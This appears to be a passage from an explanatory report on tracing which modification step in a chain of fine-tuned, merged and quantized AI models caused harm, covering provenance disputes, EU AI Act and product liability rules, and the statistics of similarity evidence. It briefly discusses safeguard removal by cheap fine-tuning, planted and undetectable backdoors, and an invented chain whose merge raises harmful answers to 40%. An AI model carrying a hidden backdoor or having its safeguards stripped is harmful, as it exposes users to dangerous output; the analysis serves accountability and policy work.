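Nex-AGI and Sionic AI each supported a claim about a model's origin with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Nex-AGI's claim led to an admission because it compared changes made by fine-tuning, which usually have a similarity near 0 when the fine-tunes are separate. Sionic AI's claim led to a retraction because it compared LayerNorm weights, which can have a similarity of 0.99 even without the alleged link between the models.

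An accuser therefore needs a baseline of unrelated pairs, which should resemble the disputed pair in every other respect. For Rio, that means other fine-tunes of Qwen3.5, preferably ones that also specialize in coding. Comparing Rio with a Llama model instead would have made every Qwen fine-tune look suspicious. For Solar, the baseline should be independently trained models with similar LayerNorm layers, and for Pangu, independent models with similar depth and attention layers.

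The size of the baseline matters too. One unrelated pair at 0.99 was enough to show that such a score doesn't have to indicate copying, but showing that the false positive rate is low would take many comparable pairs. An accuser who first searches hundreds of models for the closest match needs a much larger baseline, because the highest of many scores will be high even if none of the models are related.

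All the main parties had something at stake. Nex-AGI wanted credit for a model that was attracting attention, and Ko ran another Korean AI company. Upstage was competing for a place in the government program and, according to KoreaTechDesk, preparing to sell shares to the public. These interests are a good reason to insist on calculations that others can repeat, though they don't make the parties' measurements wrong. Sionic AI published the scripts for its second analysis. In the Rio case, IplanRio's confirmation of the merge is especially strong evidence because, unlike its explanation for the mistake, it went against the company's interest.

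Training records are most useful to a wrongly accused developer. A complete set of checkpoints can show where the weights came from, even when a low similarity score leaves open the possibility of a disguised copy. Similar records could show whether Rio's further training took place, but they would have to date from before the complaint, since IplanRio could have done the training afterward.

These disputes were all about origin, and none of the measurements identified the cause of a harmful behavior. In another public case, where the model's ancestry was never in doubt, people did connect a change in behavior to one step. They linked the return of refusals in Perplexity's R1-1776 to quantization by giving the model the same questions before and after that step.

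## What the law asks of each party, and how strong the evidence would have to be

The disputes over Rio and Solar were mostly about credit and reputation. If a modified model injures somebody, a regulator or a court may have to decide who is responsible, and new EU rules often let them do so without knowing which step caused the harm. The two most important laws are the AI Act, which gives companies duties that apply whether or not anything goes wrong, and a new product liability directive, which determines who has to compensate an injured person.

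### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, on the "provider". A provider is the party that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The duties took effect in August 2025 and became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

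The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another party's model becomes the provider of the result. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm associated with the most advanced models). The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

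Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original figure instead use a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data. Someone who fine-tunes all of a model's weights therefore reaches the threshold with about a third as much data as the original developer used, or 5 trillion tokens if the developer used 15 trillion. Fine-tuning on 10,000 conversations of 500 tokens each uses 5 million tokens, a millionth of that threshold, but can be more than enough to remove a model's safeguards.

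Merging and quantization need almost no training compute. In the invented chain, the merge that produced D raised the rate of harmful answers from at most 4% to 40%, but D's maker would be far below the threshold. The indicator also seems to apply to each modifier separately, so five parties in a row could each use a tenth of the original compute without any of them becoming a provider.

The Commission reasoned that a modification this large would probably change the model significantly and use enough new data to justify new documentation. It didn't design the threshold to detect dangerous changes. A much lower threshold would impose the same paperwork on thousands of hobbyists whose changes are mostly harmless. Compute is only an indicator, so the Commission could in principle treat a smaller modification as significant. But a loss of safeguards might not qualify, because a model that stops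 refusing requests may have the same capabilities as before.

If no modifier in the chain becomes a provider, only A's developer has a provider's duties, and those duties concern A. A developer whose model has systemic risk must keep assessing and reducing that risk for as long as the model is in use. But Casper and colleagues point out that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning more difficult.

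California's legislature passed a different rule in 2024 in SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A fine-tuned copy would have counted as a new model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the copy would have remained a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing catastrophic harm. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could reliably attribute such harm to the model or derivative that caused it.

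### What the AI Act's records would show

A provider under the AI Act must produce technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results, along with information for companies that build the model into their own systems. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Someone who becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only the modification.

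The technical documentation would be the most useful part for tracing a fault, because it should explain how the provider carried out a step and how the resulting model performed. But providers must give it only to regulators who ask for it, and don't have to publish it. Providers of open-source models don't have to produce this documentation or the information for other companies unless the model has systemic risk, but they still need the copyright policy and the public summary.

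To qualify for the exemption, the provider must use a license that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and must publish the weights and information about its architecture and use. Such models are only partly transparent to an investigator, though EU legislators reasoned that they are already transparent. She can use the weights to test a checkpoint, but the weights don't show which data and settings produced it.

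Article 25 of the AI Act applies a different test to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, becomes the provider of that system regardless of how much compute the change used.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the earlier provider to help the new one, where relevant, by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine. However, the earlier provider can avoid the duty by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, and many providers will probably do so.

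Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model for it. Publishers of open-source tools are exempt, except those who publish general-purpose models. The requirement seems poorly suited to public repositories, where a company can download a model without contacting its maker. The problem isn't urgent, because the July regulation postponed the main high-risk rules. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

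The regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order companies to preserve data and documents. This could help in a case like Rio's, where the publisher deleted many of the weight files after the complaint. But the power applies mainly to systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and to those that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities would normally handle a system a company built on someone else's model.

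### A ban that can depend on the size of a modification

One of the 2026 amendments does require regulators to consider what a modification changed. Since December 2, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system has another purpose, its provider breaks the ban only if such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

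According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. A regulator may therefore have to decide whether a released model could already produce it or whether somebody had to modify the model significantly first. To identify the step that introduced the ability, the regulator would need to compare the original and modified versions.

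The European Union's regulation doesn't define a significant modification. A base model's developer could argue that a small adapter is one, because training it takes some skill and a suitable dataset. A regulator could reply that any user can attach a published adapter in a minute. Under the regulation's preamble, corrective measures are expected only where they are reasonable for the system in question, and open-source release is a factor to consider. A developer that has released the weights can't correct other people's copies.

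### Who has to compensate an injured person

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to pay for damage caused by their defective products, even if nobody was careless. It covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Member states implement the directive through their own laws, and no court has yet applied it to a product.

Software counts as a product. AI models don't appear in the definitions, but a component can be any intangible item, so a model inside an app would very probably count as one. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect.

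Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to their property, unless they use it only for work, and for the loss or corruption of data, unless they use it for work at all. This excludes many harms that a bad modification could cause. For example, if a model's safeguards fail and a criminal uses it to defraud a company, the company can't claim under the directive.

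Several parties can be liable for one injury. The manufacturer of the final product is liable for any defective component it built in, and the component's maker is also liable if the component made the product defective. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available counts as a manufacturer. A license that disclaims all responsibility doesn't limit an injured person's claim.

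Other product safety rules may define a substantial modification. Where they set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Both conditions concern the effect of the modification, so a ten-minute fine-tune could meet them. But developers of open-weight models know that people remove safeguards, and a careful developer will say so in its risk assessment. Under a literal reading of the first condition, the definition would then exclude the removal of safeguards because the developer foresaw it. The modifier might still be liable as the developer of a new product, or for publishing the model under its own name.

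An open-source license could also make A's developer responsible for changes by people it had never heard of. The directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and a court could regard a license that lets anyone modify the model as consent. A court might well require consent to a specific modification instead, but the directive's articles don't settle the point.

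The biggest exception is for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who merges two models and gives away the result isn't liable under the directive, but a company that builds the merged model into a paid app is, even if the merge alone caused the problem. Free software that a company supplies as part of its business doesn't qualify for the exception.

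### The invented chain under the directive

Suppose a company sells a health-advice app that runs E, the 4-bit model at the end of the invented chain, and a user is injured after following its harmful advice. Suppose also that every party in the chain acted commercially and released its model after the directive's starting date. The table gives one reading of each party's position.

| Party | Possible role | Best defense based on the chain | Evidence that would help |
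|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of A | component maker | The defect probably did not exist when A went on the market | Tests of A as released |
| Makers of B and C | component makers | The defect is due to the design of the product that combined their models | Merges that leave out one update |
| Maker of D | manufacturer | None obvious | |
| Maker of E | manufacturer or distributor | It only passed on D, whose maker it can name | Matching results for D and E |
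| App company | manufacturer of the app | None obvious | |

The defenses of A, B and C all depend on step attribution. When A's developer released it, 2% of its answers were harmful, which supports that developer's defense. The defense would be weaker if the harmful material had been in A all along and later steps only unmasked it. A court would then have to decide whether people are entitled to expect safeguards that survive ordinary fine-tuning. It would also have to decide whether A is still a "component" of E, since the merge blended A's weights with other changes and no separate part of the file corresponds to A.

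The quantization that produced E left the rate of harmful answers at 40%, so it didn't increase the risk and probably wasn't a substantial modification. But E's maker could still be liable as a manufacturer if it published the model as its own product, and proving that the defect came from D wouldn't help. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when its product went on the market, but this defect was already in E by then.

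If E's maker counts only as a distributor, its duties are much lighter. A distributor becomes liable when the injured person can't identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. Crediting the parent model could therefore help E's maker avoid liability.

The directive gives people who modify a product a separate defense if the defect is in a part that the modification didn't affect. This makes sense for a car with new brakes and a faulty steering column, but it is hard to apply to a fine-tune or a merge, which may change every weight slightly while leaving most behaviors alone. A modifier could argue that the relevant "part" is a behavior rather than a set of weights, and support this with tests from before and after the step.

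Any company in the chain might also avoid liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. An app company might cite the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable to argue that no efficient test could have found the one in the model it used. This defense wouldn't work for the invented chain, because a few hundred ordinary prompts would have revealed the problem.

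### Evidence that a court can order or presume

An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. She doesn't have to prove which step caused the defect. In the invented case, she could show that the app gave dangerous advice and that following it hurt her, without knowing that B, C and D exist.

Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company she is suing to disclose relevant evidence. The European Union's directive limits such orders to what is necessary and proportionate, and lets courts protect trade secrets. A court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could matter if it consists of a terabyte of checkpoints.

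The order covers only evidence that the company has. The app company can disclose its logs and test results, but it probably never had the datasets used to train B and C. The injured person might also have to sue the makers of B and C to get their records under the directive, and those makers may be anonymous in a real chain.

The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the damage resulted from an obvious malfunction, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove but the injured person has shown that it is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

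These rules shift much of the work of tracing from the injured person to the companies. A company can use good records in its defense, but it may struggle to show that the defect came later if it kept none. However, the directive doesn't directly punish a company for records it never made, because a court can order disclosure only of evidence that exists.

Slow tracing is also less likely to make a claim too late, because the three-year deadline for suing starts only when the injured person knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. But the right to compensation generally expires after ten years.

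### How strong a match would have to be

A company that wants to shift blame may need to prove that its model descends from somebody else's. The law doesn't set a required similarity score. The nearest thing to a published standard is Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution, a set of rules for labeling related models. Chang and colleagues explain that it accepts official documentation that names the parent and the method, verification of checkpoints, or an authoritative third-party analysis, but not statistical similarity alone.

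Their own tests of NVIDIA's Nemotron models show why. Some of these models started from Qwen weights, some from Llama weights and some from NVIDIA's own. For each model, the researchers found the 100 models with the most similar behavior in a catalog of 1,159 and calculated what share were Qwen models. They repeated this with a measure based on weights, using the 15 nearest neighbors in a smaller catalog.

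| Documented source of weights | Average Qwen share, by behavior | Range, by behavior | Average Qwen share, by weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28.1% | 0–54% | 20.9% |
| NVIDIA | 20.4% | 1–38% | 11.9% |
| Llama | 3.9% | 0–18% | 0.0% |
| Whole catalog, for comparison | 14.9% | | 12.0% |

The averages follow the documented ancestry, and with the behavioral measure, chance would produce an ordering this strong only about twice in 100,000 tries. But the ranges overlap so much that the measure could easily be wrong about a single model. At least one model made from Qwen weights had no Qwen models among its neighbors, while Qwen models made up 38% of the neighbors of one made from NVIDIA's own weights. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which might explain some of the resemblance, although Chang and colleagues couldn't confirm this.

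This neighbor count is much cruder than the best weight comparisons, for which Cisco's rule may be too strict. Nex-AGI's evidence that Rio was a merge consisted mostly of similarity measurements, and it was convincing before IplanRio admitted anything. Cisco's rule would still have required confirmation from an authoritative third party or a check against the actual checkpoints. That requirement is sensible for a public database of accusations, but a court can weigh a similarity score together with the other evidence.

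How much a match proves also depends on how the investigator found the candidate. Suppose that she searches a large repository in which 1 candidate in 1,000 is truly related to the suspect model. Her test detects 95% of related models and wrongly flags 0.1% of unrelated ones. Among 100,000 candidates, 100 are related, and the test finds 95 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 99,900 unrelated models. The chance that any one match is correct is therefore

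(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.49

Civil courts in many countries require a claim to be more likely true than false. This match would narrowly fail that standard, even though the test correctly rules out 99.9% of unrelated models.

If the model's configuration file lists the candidate as its parent, and that alone makes the link about 50% likely, the same test result would raise the probability to 99.9%. A judge should therefore ask whether the accuser had a reason to suspect this pair or picked it out of thousands because it scored highest.

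If the search is the investigator's only evidence and they want to be 95% sure, the false positive rate has to be about 1 in 20,000. Showing by experiment that a test is this reliable would take about 60,000 independent comparisons of unrelated models with no false matches. Bin Adil and Aamir had 107 unrelated pairs for their lineage tool. A test with a mathematically exact p-value, such as the first one by Zhu and colleagues, doesn't need so many comparisons, but a court would have to accept its assumptions. Running a second, similar test on the same weights may add little, because whatever caused a false match in the first test could also cause one in the second.

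U.S. federal courts check whether expert evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, judges have considered, among other factors, whether anyone has tested the method and what its error rate is. An expert on model lineage should expect questions about both. An AUROC of 1.0 on 50 pairs of small models doesn't establish the method's error rate on a disputed model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

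Proving descent is also only part of the case. Suppose a claim requires proof that E descends from B, that B's update caused the harm, and that B's maker was negligent. If each element is 75% likely and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 42%. Courts usually consider each element separately, so the claim could succeed even though at least one element is probably false. An expert should at least report the uncertainty about each element, so that a very strong lineage result doesn't make the others seem equally certain.

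### Fault, shared liability and duties on the deployer

Legislators could make liability depend on fault at a particular step, so that the person who pays is the one who behaved badly, such as a modifier who planted a backdoor or knowingly published a dangerous model. This is attractive because it gives every modifier a reason to be careful and spares someone who quantized a model in good faith. It also lets people share experimental work without being liable for everything strangers later do with it.

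Under fault-based liability, the injured person gets nothing until somebody identifies the step that caused the harm, and perhaps not even then. In the invented chain, B's and C's makers published models that seemed safe. D's maker should probably have tested the merge before releasing it, but if D came with a clear warning that it was untested, a court might find no one in the chain at fault. Fault-based liability also gives makers a reason to stay anonymous and keep poor records, because both make fault harder to prove.

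Joint liability lets the injured person claim the full amount from any liable party, who can then try to recover part of it from the others. The European Union's directive broadly works this way. The injured person doesn't have to understand the chain of modifications, and the companies that understand it have an incentive to produce evidence when they argue over how much each should pay.

Dividing the compensation among the makers still requires step attribution, and the directive leaves the method of division to national law. In the invented chain, Shapley's averaging method would split the compensation almost equally among the makers of B, C and D if it counted the merge as a participant. A court that divided it by fault might make D's maker pay all of it for releasing an untested merge.

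In practice, the app company could have trouble recovering the money. If B's maker is a hobbyist outside the directive, the company can't recover that share under the directive. A small company that makes software components can also ask its customers to waive their right to recover money from it. In either case, the cost will tend to stay with whichever large company the injured person sued. Developers of base models could reasonably object to paying for changes they didn't make, and some might stop releasing weights if courts treated an open license as consent to every modification.

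The third approach puts the main duty on the final deployer, the company that offers the model to users. Only the deployer can test the exact file people use, with the right precision, system prompt and connected tools. It also decides whether to release the product and usually has the logs. Perplexity could have caught the refusals in R1-1776 by testing the 8-bit model it was actually serving.

Under this approach, an injured person can be compensated without anyone identifying which step caused the behavior. The deployer may still want to know, to fix the model or choose a better parent model, but that can wait until the injured person has been paid. The approach works less well for rare or deliberately hidden behaviors, which a deployer could miss despite careful testing. It may also leave a malicious modifier with nothing to pay.

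On balance, there is a good case for making the deployer pay first and letting it recover money from others when it has strong evidence that their step caused the harm. The deployer would then have to do the tracing, and it has more resources for that than most injured people. Liability for fault would still be useful against people who tamper with models deliberately, because a deployer is least likely to catch their changes by testing.

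None of this helps someone who downloads E from a hobbyist's page and runs it on her own computer. She has no deployer to sue, and the directive doesn't cover software supplied outside a commercial activity. It allows member states to set up compensation schemes for people who are injured by defective products and can't hold anyone liable, but it's doubtful that this permission extends to software the directive excludes.
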